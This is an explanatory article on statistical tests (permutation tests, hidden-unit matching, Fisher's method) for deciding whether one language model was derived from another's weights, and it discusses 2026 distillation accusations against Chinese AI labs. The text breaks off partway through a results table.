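# Statistical tests for whether one neural network was fine-tuned from another

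## What a lineage test decides, and which kinds of copying it can show

A lineage test is a statistical procedure for judging whether one neural network descends from another. The tester compares the numbers stored in the two networks, or their responses to inputs, and calculates how likely the observed resemblance would be if their makers had trained them separately. Demand for such tests comes mostly from developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of computing and money, while adapting a copy of somebody else's takes far less. Further training may also change the copy's answers enough that nobody recognises it.

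The model whose owner suspects copying is the protected model. The one under suspicion is the suspect model.

### Weights, and why a derivative keeps traces of its parent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training, software sets the weights to random values, called the random initialisation. Training then processes enormous amounts of text in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's predictions of the next word.

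Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the weights of an existing model. A hospital that wants an assistant for clinical notes can train a general model further on medical text. Developers also prune models, deleting parts to make them smaller, and merge models by averaging their weights. All of these produce a derivative, a model whose maker started from another model's weights.

To make a derivative of a model, a person needs its weights. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its model Claude, so customers send text and receive text. Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and retrain those models, usually under a licence. Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known example of such an open-weight release.

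A derivative stays recognisable because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights of a network's hidden units without reordering the units. Each layer has thousands of hidden units, each corresponding to a row or column of the layer's weight matrices. Swapping unit 17 with unit 2,305, along with all their connections, leaves every output exactly the same. Which unit does which job therefore depends on the random initialisation, and there is no reason to expect the same order in two models that were initialised separately. Since a derivative keeps its parent's order, someone with both files can check whether unit 17 in one resembles unit 17 in the other, and so on for the remaining units.

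A fine-tuned model's weights lose their resemblance to the original's slowly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, examined Llemma, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The two models' weights were still far more similar than separate training would plausibly make them.

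### What an owner may suspect

The plainest case is a leak or a theft. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the head of the French company Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a business partner that had been given early access. Mistral recognised its own model, but an owner who found a retrained version under another name would need a test.

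Miqu also shows that descent from another model does not prove wrongdoing. Zhu and colleagues tested the leaked model and confirmed that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2-70B, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's model, which Meta had published for others to build on. Much reuse is open. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American company that sells programming tools, used Kimi, an open-weight family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to help build its coding agent Composer 2.

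Xu and colleagues describe third parties who make minimal changes to a released model and redistribute it in breach of its licence, which may forbid commercial use or require credit to the original developers. Their example is Llama3-V, which its team released in 2024 without crediting the model it came from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. After public scrutiny, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model. In a case like this, the owner can use a lineage test to establish descent, which is one of the facts they need. Whether the licence forbade the use, and what rights anyone has in a file of weights, are legal questions that comparing models cannot settle.

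A developer may also announce that a model was "trained from scratch" when it began from someone else's weights. The licence may permit this reuse, but the false claim still misleads customers, investors or a government that paid for an independent national model. Public disputes over models from Huawei and from South Korean developers were about such claims. A mistaken test harms the accused most in this situation, because a company that really did start from random weights has few quick ways to prove it.

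### The question in statistical form

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester holds until the data make it hard to hold. For lineage, the null hypothesis is that the two models are independent. Zhu and colleagues write it as

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models and the symbol ⊥ means statistical independence: knowing one gives no information about the other. They then specify what they count as random. Each finished model is the result of applying a learning algorithm *A* to a set of starting weights, so θ₁ = *A*₁(θ₁⁰) and θ₂ = *A*₂(θ₂⁰), where the raised zero marks the weights before training. The algorithm *A* takes in everything else: the choice of training data, the order of the batches, all design decisions, and even the random numbers drawn along the way. They treat it as fixed. If the two sets of starting weights are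 independent, so are the models. If the maker of the second model started from the first, then θ₂ = *A*(θ₁), and independence fails.

Two models with different initialisations therefore count as independent even if one company trained both on identical data with an identical recipe. This convention is sensible when the question is copying, because most language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books and give similar answers to many questions for that reason alone. The p-values of Zhu and colleagues are valid whatever data either model was trained on, so overlapping training data does not make a false accusation more likely.

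Rejecting the null hypothesis that two models are independent does not show that one was fine-tuned from the other. Both may descend from a common ancestor, or one may contain a few layers copied from the other. A small p-value indicates that the models share a history, but identifying that history takes more evidence.

A tester can also examine random choices other than the initialisation, such as the order of the training text, which the developer's software shuffles before or during training. A language model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text from late in its training than to text from early on. An owner who kept a record of the order can therefore test whether the suspect model's probabilities show the same trend across that order. The null hypothesis is now that the suspect model is independent of that particular shuffle. This holds for a rival's model trained on the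 same documents in an independently shuffled order, but not for one fine-tuned from the owner's weights, which already carry the effects of the shuffle. The initialisation and shuffle hypotheses are usually both true or both false, but they can differ for a model whose maker used the protected model's outputs but not its weights.

A small invented example shows how the numbers work. Suppose that a tester has both files and computes a similarity score of 0.42 between the protected and the suspect model. This score is the test statistic. By itself it means little, since nobody knows what two unrelated models of this kind would score. So the tester makes 99 copies of the protected model, randomly shuffles the hidden units in each, and scores every copy against the suspect model. If the models are independent, the protected model's actual order of units is just one more random order, and 0.42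 is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. The p-value is the share of those 100 scores, the real one included, that reach 0.42 or more:

p = (1 + *k*) / (*T* + 1)

where *T* is the number of shuffled copies and *k* is the number that score at least as high as the real pair. With *k* = 0 the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. With *k* = 29 it is 0.30, and the resemblance is nothing out of the ordinary.

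Suppose further that the tester decides beforehand to report a derivative whenever p is 0.01 or less, and applies this rule to 1,000 models that are in fact independent. About ten of them will be flagged by chance, and these are false positives. If the tester also examines 50 true derivatives and catches 45, the test has a power of 90%. Power and the false-positive rate are separate properties, since a test that never flagged anything would have no false positives but also no power.

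It is a common mistake to read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the suspect model is not a derivative. In the example, ten of the 55 models the tester flagged, or 18%, were not derivatives. That share depends on how many true derivatives were in the pool, which the p-value doesn't measure. It is also a common mistake to treat a large p-value as proof that the model wasn't copied. Zhu and colleagues point out that an adversary can fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units, and that their shuffling test is then unlikely to give a small p-value even though the whole model was copied.

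A test is exact if its false-positive rate can be proved mathematically. For the shuffling procedure, Zhu and colleagues prove that when the models are independent, and the training of the protected model meets certain conditions, each of the possible p-values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 is equally likely. The rate of ten false positives per thousand follows from this result. For other tests, researchers estimated the false-positive rate by trying them on models known to be unrelated, so the estimate is only as good as that collection of models.

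### Distillation leaves no trace in the weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the fullest form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns 90% to one next word and 8% to another, which gives the student more information than the right answer alone. A developer who can only send queries can still train on the teacher's written answers. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and they also use each other's models. Thinking Machines, an American company, generated early training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune.

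A distilled student starts from random weights or another model's weights, and none of the teacher's weights are copied into it. Zhu and colleagues therefore class it as independent of its teacher. The two are not strictly independent in the probabilistic sense, because the teacher's weights shape its answers and those answers shape the student, but the shuffling test is still valid. Shuffling the teacher's hidden units changes none of its outputs, so a student trained only on those outputs cannot have inherited the units' order. The teacher's real order is no more likely to match the student than a random shuffle is, and the p-value behaves as it would for two unrelated models. Distillation therefore cannot cause a false positive in this test, but the test also has no power to detect distillation, however much of the teacher's output the student learned from.

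A model can therefore start from one model's weights and be trained on another model's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models, which are open-weight families from Alibaba and Meta, on text generated by its own large model R1. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, notes that DeepSeek published the weights and lists the licences of the base models alongside its own permission to distil. A test based on initialisation would trace these small models to Qwen or Llama but would find no link to R1, even though they learned much of what they can do from it.

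The case is less clear for the hypothesis about training order. The teacher's answers might in principle carry a faint trace of the order in which it saw its training text, and a student could pick some of that up. The student would then not be formally independent of that order, though a test may or may not have enough power to detect this.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

This distinction matters because the most prominent copying accusations of 2026 were about distillation. In February, OpenAI sent the US House Select Committee on China a memo alleging that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had been distilling its ChatGPT models over the previous year. Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* reported that DeepSeek had not publicly commented.

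Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which it said that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. The company identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts, it wrote, shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic, and metadata led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was running and checked its timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of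 MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. None of the three laboratories had responded when TechInformed published its account.

Anthropic's evidence from user accounts can show very well who collected Claude's answers and on what scale. It is less direct evidence that a released model learned from them, because the training took place on the laboratories' own computers, where Anthropic could not see it, so that conclusion rests on timing and motive. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic's post contains totals, descriptions and an approximation of one typical prompt, while the company shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. By contrast, anyone with a computer can rerun a lineage test when both sets of weights are public.

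The next accusation concerned a single model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (Reuters, 2026). Fable was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. Kratsios added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and that the platform could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He did not describe the information he cited. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

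The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3's answer identified it as Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which found that a significant share of K3's answers did so. These answers suggest that text written by Claude reached K3's training data. They are weaker evidence of a covert campaign, because transcripts of conversations with Claude are all over the web and a developer can collect them without opening an account. The Insider also suggested that K3's origin might become clearer once Moonshot published the full weights, which it had promised to do on 27 July. But comparing initialisations would not help settle Kratsios's accusation of distillation. Anthropic could compare K3's weights with Fable's and get a p-value of 0.5 even if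 the accusation were true. A tiny p-value would point to the theft of Fable's weights, a more serious act that Kratsios did not allege.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the industry's behalf in July. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

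On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a far more detailed joint advisory, which The Next Web describes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory listed DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and, for most of them, the models they had allegedly targeted. The agencies alleged, for instance, that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They said the companies used fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip identifying data from requests, and a grey market of proxies that hide where requests come from. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese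 government awareness". Neither The Next Web nor AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported any comparison of models among the grounds for these charges.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and the replies again came from the government. AP reported that the Commerce Ministry dismissed the charges as groundless and accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards". The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to its own technological strength. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's more specific argument that American developers have themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 is an example, although Moonshot publishes that model's weights, while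 Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding nearly 300,000 of Moonshot's customers' requests to Anthropic, mostly to the Opus model, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic believes that Moonshot also trained on those answers. Moonshot declined to comment. If the accusation is true, a tester who sent questions to the Kimi service during that period could have been measuring Claude itself, and would then have found a near-perfect resemblance to Claude whatever Kimi's weights contained. 林 concludes that outsiders can test published weights, but only a company's service architecture and processing records can confirm which model answered an online request.

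### What the tester holds

The choice of test depends mainly on access. An owner with weight access can read the suspect model's parameters, while one with only query access can send inputs and read the answers, or sometimes the probabilities behind them. Those answers are much more useful if the owner kept records of the protected model's training or trained a fingerprint into it, which is a secret behaviour that derivatives should inherit.

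| What the tester holds | Test available | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights, with the same architecture and the hidden units in their original order | Compare the two models unit by unit, and rank the result against randomly shuffled copies | Exact p-value, which Zhu and colleagues prove under conditions on how the owner trained the protected model |
| Both sets of weights, after someone rearranged the units or changed the architecture | Match up the hidden units first, then measure how similar they are | No proof; on 141 pairs of independent models the output behaved like a p-value in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues |
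| Query access, plus the owner's record of the training order | Check whether the suspect model's probabilities for the training texts follow the recorded order | Exact p-value, provided that the owner shuffled the texts at random |
| Query access alone | Check whether the suspect model agrees with the protected model more often than reference models (models known to be independent) do | Approximate; it depends on how well the reference models represent ordinary resemblance |
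| Query access, plus a planted fingerprint | Send the secret prompts and count the secret answers | Can be exact if the owner drew the secret answers at random; works only if the owner planted the fingerprint before the copying |

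## Computing an exact p-value from two sets of weights

Zhu and colleagues prove that their p-value is exact in what they call the constrained setting, where the models share an architecture and their hidden units are still in the original order. The proof relies on a symmetry of neural networks, in which a network's output does not depend on the order of its hidden units and ordinary training treats every position alike.

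### Why the order of hidden units is arbitrary

A Llama-type language model is a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different words in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each word separately. The MLP contains the hidden units, 11,008 per block. It takes in a list *x* of 4,096 numbers that represents a word in its context, and computes

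f(*x*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ (*Ux*))

Here *G* and *U* are weight matrices with one row per hidden unit, *D* is one with a column per hidden unit, σ is a fixed function applied to each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The activation of unit 17, for example, is the dot product of *x* with row 17 of *U*, multiplied by σ of the dot product of *x* with row 17 of *G*. Column 17 of *D* sets how much that activation adds to each of the MLP's 4,096 outputs.

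The output is therefore a sum over the units, and a sum is the same in any order. In matrix form, let π be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of whatever it multiplies. Reordering the units replaces (*G*, *U*, *D*) with (π*G*, π*U*, *D*πᵀ), and the output becomes

*D*πᵀ(σ(π*Gx*) ⊙ (π*Ux*)) = *D*πᵀπ(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ (*Ux*)) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ (*Ux*))

The first step works because σ and ⊙ act entry by entry, and the second because πᵀ undoes π. Networks without the gate *G* have the same symmetry. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the rule for a stack of simple layers: the weight matrix *W*ₗ of layer *l* becomes *P*ₗ*W*ₗ*P*ₗ₋₁ᵀ. Each layer then cancels the reordering of the layer below.

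A tester can reorder the units of each MLP separately. The 4,096 numbers that pass between blocks also have an arbitrary order, but all the blocks share the same list, so the tester has to apply one reordering to every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Even a single MLP has 11,008! orderings, a number with nearly 40,000 digits.

### Conditions on the protected model

To measure how much resemblance arises by chance, a tester would ideally retrain the protected model many times from new random weights and score each result against the suspect model. This is too expensive for a large language model. Reordered copies of the protected model take little compute to make, and they can replace the retrained models if training was as likely to produce each copy as the original. Zhu and colleagues give two definitions that together guarantee this equal likelihood. In both, Π is the set of reorderings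 and π is any one of them.

A probability distribution *P* over weights is Π-invariant if, for θ drawn from *P*, θ and π(θ) have the same distribution for every π in Π. Standard initialisation has this property because the software draws every hidden unit's starting weights by the same rule. For example, swapping units 17 and 2,305 in the starting weights gives a set of weights that was equally likely to be drawn.

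A learning algorithm *A* is Π-equivariant if

π(*A*(θ⁰)) = *A*(π(θ⁰))

for any starting weights θ⁰. In other words, reordering the units after training gives exactly the same weights as reordering them first and then running the same training on the same data. Gradient descent, the basic training method, has this property. At each step it subtracts from every weight a small multiple of the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change with that weight. A unit's gradient depends on its own weights and on the rest of the network, but not on its position in the list. If two units swap places, their gradients swap places too, and so do their updated weights. This is true of every step, so it is true of the whole training run. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, and these move with the unit as well.

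Together, the two properties imply that a reordered copy π(θ₁) of the protected model θ₁ = *A*(θ₁⁰) has the same distribution as θ₁. The copy equals *A*(π(θ₁⁰)), the model that the same training would have produced from reordered starting weights, and those starting weights were as probable as the real ones.

The protected model may itself be a fine-tuned model. The algorithm *A* then includes every stage of training, from the initial random weights to the final model, and it is equivariant if each stage is equivariant.

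### The test, with three hidden units

Zhu and colleagues call the shuffling procedure PermTest. The tester draws *T* reorderings π₁, …, π_*T* independently and uniformly at random, then scores each reordered copy of the protected model against the suspect model. If *k* copies score at least as high as the protected model in its original order, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1).

Suppose a protected model has three hidden units with two weights each, A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−1, −1). One suspect model is derived from it, with units (1.9, 0.2), (0.1, 1.8) and (−1.1, −0.8). Another is independent, with units (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (2, −1). The test statistic multiplies each protected weight by the suspect weight in the same position and adds up the products. Three units have only six orderings, so the tester can compute the statistic for all of them by hand.

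| Order of the protected model's units | Score against the derivative | Score against the independent model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (the real order) | 9.3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2.5 | −1 |
| B, C, A | −3.7 | 6 |
| C, A, B | −3.5 | −6 |
| C, B, A | −0.7 | 4 |

The real order scores highest of the six against the derivative, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. It scores third highest against the independent model, so p = 3/6 = 0.5. With three units, even a perfect copy cannot give a p-value below 1/6, because the real order has a one-in-six chance of scoring highest against an independent model.

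Real models have so many orderings that this limit no longer matters, and the smallest possible p-value depends instead on the number of copies. It is 0.01 for *T* = 99. A larger *T* lowers it but takes more computation. *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) reports that researchers commonly use 100 to 5,000 random reorderings for a test at the 0.05 level. It adds that using few reorderings reduces power and makes results harder to replicate, because another tester will draw different reorderings and get a somewhat different p-value. A tester can address the replication problem by publishing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws.

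New implementations of the test should use (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1). The pseudocode in Zhu and colleagues' paper counts the copies that score lower than the real pair, adds one, divides by *T* + 1 and subtracts the result from one, which gives a p-value of 0 when the real pair beats every copy. Their theorem and their reported minimum of 0.01 both fit (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1). *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) describes such zeros as a common fault in permutation software. A test that used every ordering could never return zero, because the real order is one of them, and using fewer orderings cannot make the evidence stronger.

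### Why the p-value is exact

Under the null hypothesis, the suspect model θ₂ carries no information about the protected model θ₁. If we hold θ₂ fixed and apply a random reordering ρ to θ₁ before the test, the probabilities don't change, because ρ(θ₁) has the same distribution as θ₁.

The tester believes that ρ(θ₁) is the original and makes *T* copies of it, π₁ρ(θ₁), π₂ρ(θ₁) and so on. Reshuffling a shuffled deck of cards gives a random order that can't be predicted from the previous one. In the same way, ρ(θ₁) and its copies are *T* + 1 independent random orderings of the same units. They are therefore exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes the original from the copies. The original's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *T* + 1 scores, so the p-value is equally likely to be any of 1/(*T* + 1), 2/(*T* + 1), …, 1.

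Zhu and colleagues break ties at random, which keeps the probabilities exactly equal. The formula (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1) instead counts every tie as evidence against fine-tuning. This can raise the p-value but never lower it, so it cannot make false positives more common.

The card-shuffling step requires that the reorderings form a group, meaning that applying any two in succession gives another member of the set, and that the set also contains the reverse of each. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (2019) identifies this as the key to the argument behind permutation tests. With four or more units, the proof does not cover a test that uses only the original order and the reorderings that move every unit, because together they do not form a group. A tester might choose such reorderings to ensure that each copy differs from the original. Drawing from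 all orderings with equal probability is simpler and meets the requirement.

The argument works for any data with a suitable symmetry. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) applies it to regression and traces it to Wassily Hoeffding's 1952 work. Zhu and colleagues' contribution was to recognise that neural network training also has such a symmetry.

The proof doesn't depend on how the suspect's maker trained θ₂, as long as the two models are independent. The false-positive rate stays the same whatever data, algorithm and starting weights the maker used, even if the maker is lying about them. The owner needs to know only that their own training met the two conditions, which they can check in their own records.

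The proof does not guarantee that the test will detect a copy if its hidden units were shuffled afterwards. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), shuffling the MLP units of derivatives from four model families removed more than 93% of their raw weight similarity to the parent.

### Training that breaks the symmetry

The conditions fail if training depends on a unit's position. Zhu and colleagues give an example they call contrived, in which the algorithm gives each hidden unit a different learning rate based on its number. If unit 1 always learned faster than unit 11,008, the same training would no longer be equally likely to produce a model and a reordered copy of it.

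A more practical worry is that two unrelated developers might both use a tool that sorts hidden units from the largest weights to the smallest before release. The units of both models would then be in a comparable order, and a statistic that responds to the size of weights could give a small p-value even though the models are unrelated. If only one developer sorts, the p-value is still valid for any statistic that stays the same when both models are reordered in the same way, such as the distance between their weights. For such a statistic, shuffling one model is equivalent to applying the reverse shuffle to the other, so only one of the models needs to meet the conditions.

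When a network is trained with dropout, reordering its hidden units before training no longer gives the same result as reordering them afterward. Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Since *A* includes every random choice made during training, it fixes which positions are switched off at each step, for example units 3, 17 and 40 at step 1. If unit 17 had started in position 2,305, it would have been switched off at different steps and would have ended with different weights.

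Zhu and colleagues deal with this by letting *A* be random, so that *A*(θ⁰) is a distribution over finished models. The condition is then that reordering before training and reordering after it lead to the same distribution, even if individual runs differ. Dropout satisfies this when it selects units without regard to position, and the p-value is again exact. The random selections and initial weights of one model must now be independent of those of the other. This complication seldom arises with language models, whose developers typically no longer use dropout.

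A valid test can also mislead when two developers generate their initial weights with the same code, architecture and random seed. Their models then start from identical weights, and the test may report a relationship although neither developer copied from the other. The null hypothesis is false in this case, because the two initialisations were not independent, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone had copied a model. An accused developer who can produce the seed and the initialisation code can use them to show that the shared starting weights did not come from copying.

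### A faster statistic

PermTest accepts any statistic, but each copy requires a new comparison of all the weights. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the tester needs 999,999 copies of a model with billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis is already known.

The test first matches the hidden units of the two models. For a given block, it takes the matrix *U* from each model, which has one row per hidden unit, and computes the cosine similarity of every row in one with every row in the other. Cosine similarity is 1 when two rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For Llama 2-7B, this gives an 11,008 × 11,008 table of about 121 million similarities. A standard assignment algorithm then pairs each unit of the protected model with a different unit of the suspect model so that the total similarity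 is as high as possible.

If the suspect is a derivative, unit 1 should mostly pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. If the models are independent, all pairings are equally likely because, as before, every ordering of the protected model's units was equally likely, and reordering the units reorders the pairing in the same way. This is true of any two independent models, whatever their weights, so the tester doesn't need shuffled copies.

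The remaining step is to measure how close the pairing is to the original order. Zhu and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings. If unit *i* pairs with unit *m*(*i*) and there are *h* units,

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(*m*(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

The value is 1 if every unit pairs with its own counterpart and close to 0 for a random pairing. To turn *r* into a p-value they compute

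*t* = *r* × √((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²))

and look up the probability of a larger value in Student's *t*-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve that is almost identical to the normal curve when *h* is large.

With so many units, even a weak correlation is strong evidence. For *h* = 11,008 and *r* = 0.05, the formula gives *t* ≈ 0.05 × √(11,006/0.9975) ≈ 5.25, and the p-value is about 8 in 100 million. A correlation of 0.05 is roughly what a tester would see if one unit in twenty, or about 550 units, were paired with its own counterpart and the rest were paired at random.

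A second version of the statistic compares activations instead of weights. The tester feeds the same inputs to both models, records how strongly each hidden unit responds, and matches units with similar responses. The proof holds for any inputs, and Zhu and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens drawn at random from the models' vocabulary.

Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing* documents public code for both versions. The user names two models on Hugging Face and selects `csu` to compare weights or `csh` to compare activations. The code can also shuffle the fine-tuned model before the comparison, which is useful for a trial run on a known derivative. The p-value should be tiny without shuffling and unremarkable with it.

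### Combining the layers

One block gives one p-value, and a Llama-7B model has 32 blocks. Zhu and colleagues combine them by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

*X* = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₃₂)

If the models are independent, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, two for each block, so its mean is 64. Weak evidence that is consistent across blocks can give a very small combined p-value. For example, if every block gives p = 0.1, which would be unremarkable in a single block, then *X* = 64 × 2.303 ≈ 147 and the combined p-value is about 1.6 in 100 million.

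Fisher's method requires the 32 p-values to be independent of each other when the models are independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that they are, because the tester can reorder the hidden units of one MLP without reordering those of another. This reasoning does not extend to the attention matrices, which all share the list of 4,096 numbers that runs through the network. If that list happens to line up between two unrelated models, it does so in every block, and treating each matrix as new evidence would count one coincidence many times.

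### Exact and approximate p-values

The p-value from PermTest is exact by construction. The matching is also exact, meaning it is a perfectly random order when the models are independent. But the tester converts *r* into a p-value using the *t*-distribution, which only approximates the distribution of Spearman's correlation for a random order.

An example with five hidden units shows the error. Suppose that units 2 and 3 each pair with the other's counterpart and the other three pair correctly. Then *r* = 0.9 and *t* ≈ 3.58, and the *t*-distribution gives p ≈ 0.019. Of the 120 possible orders, only five have a correlation of at least 0.9 (the perfect order and the four that swap two neighbours), so the exact p-value is 5/120 ≈ 0.042, more than twice as large. If all five units pair correctly, *t* is infinite and the approximation gives a p-value of 0, but the exact value is 1/120.

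With 11,008 units, the approximation is very good at ordinary thresholds such as 0.01 or 0.001. Its accuracy isn't guaranteed far out in the tail, where the results for real derivatives lie. Zhu and colleagues report many p-values as ε = 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, which is near the lower limit of standard computer arithmetic and shouldn't be read as a measured probability. Fisher's method doesn't fix the problem, because it combines the approximate p-values of the blocks.

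A tester who has to defend a p-value against a hostile expert can get an exact one with little computation. The pairing of two independent models is a random order of 11,008 items, so the tester can generate a million random orders, compute *r* for each and apply the formula from PermTest. This involves no neural network, and the smallest possible p-value is about one in a million per block.

Another exact test counts the units that pair with their own counterparts. In a random order, the chance that at least *k* items land in their own places is at most 1/*k*!, because there are *h*!/(*k*!(*h* − *k*)!) ways to choose *k* items, and the chance that all *k* land in their own places is (*h* − *k*)!/*h*!. Ten correct pairs out of 11,008 therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 3.6 million. For the 550 correct pairs in the earlier example, the bound is smaller than 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, while Spearman's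 correlation gave 8 in 100 million. Spearman's correlation is much less sensitive here because it also rises with near misses, which are meaningless when unit 17 has no more to do with unit 18 than with unit 9,000.

### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tried three versions of the test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, whose origins their developers had documented. One version was PermTest with *T* = 99 and the distance between the weights as its statistic, another matched weights, and the third matched activations. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 69 share an ancestor and 141 are independent.

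All three tests detected all 69 related pairs. The distance test gave p = 0.01 for each pair, the lowest value it could give, and the two matching tests gave p = ε. For the independent pairs, the p-values from all three tests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts.

These results are strong, but they cover a narrower range of models than the number of pairs suggests. Most of the related pairs come from a single family, Llama 2 and the models that various developers fine-tuned from it, and as far as is known, none of those developers tried to hide the connection. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues describe the models as six families, but 21 models can't be divided into six families in a way that gives 69 related pairs. A Llama 2 family of twelve, plus three related pairs among the other nine models, would give 69, but that requires at least seven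 families.

The distance test cannot give a p-value below 0.01. Among 141 independent pairs, one or two should reach that value by chance, and a tester could not distinguish them from the 69 dependent pairs by p-value alone. The matching tests leave a wide gap between the p-values of the two groups.

Llemma was the hardest case among the derivatives. It had 750 billion tokens of further training, and its developers started from Code Llama, which was itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. Both matching tests still gave ε for Llemma against Llama 2.

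Zhu and colleagues later published the work at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, with the same results. The conference version gives *T* as 99 in one place and 100 in another, so the smallest possible p-value is either 1/100 or 1/101.

### The same distance, before and after permutation

Earlier researchers had concluded that comparing weights directly does not work. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the ℓ2 distance between Llama 2-7B and fourteen other models. This is the square root of the sum of squared differences between weights, averaged over the layers. The idea was that a threshold could separate derivatives of Llama 2 from independent models, because derivatives should be closer to it.

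Most derivatives were much closer to the base model than independent models were. Vicuna 1.5, a chat model, was at a distance of 4.15 and Nous-Hermes at 1.53, while three independent models were at 115 to 145. But Llemma, also a derivative, was at 189. Any threshold high enough to include Llemma would also have flagged Meta's original Llama, Salesforce's XGen and Amber, which the LLM360 project trained from scratch. The researchers abandoned direct comparison and turned to planting fingerprints.

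Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of distance in PermTest, negated so that closer models score higher. The table lists the raw distances from the earlier work beside Zhu and colleagues' p-values for the six models that appear in both.

| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | Derived from Llama 2? | Raw ℓ2 distance | p-value of the distance (PermTest) | p-value, matched weights | p-value, matched activations |
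|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (original) | No | 121 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
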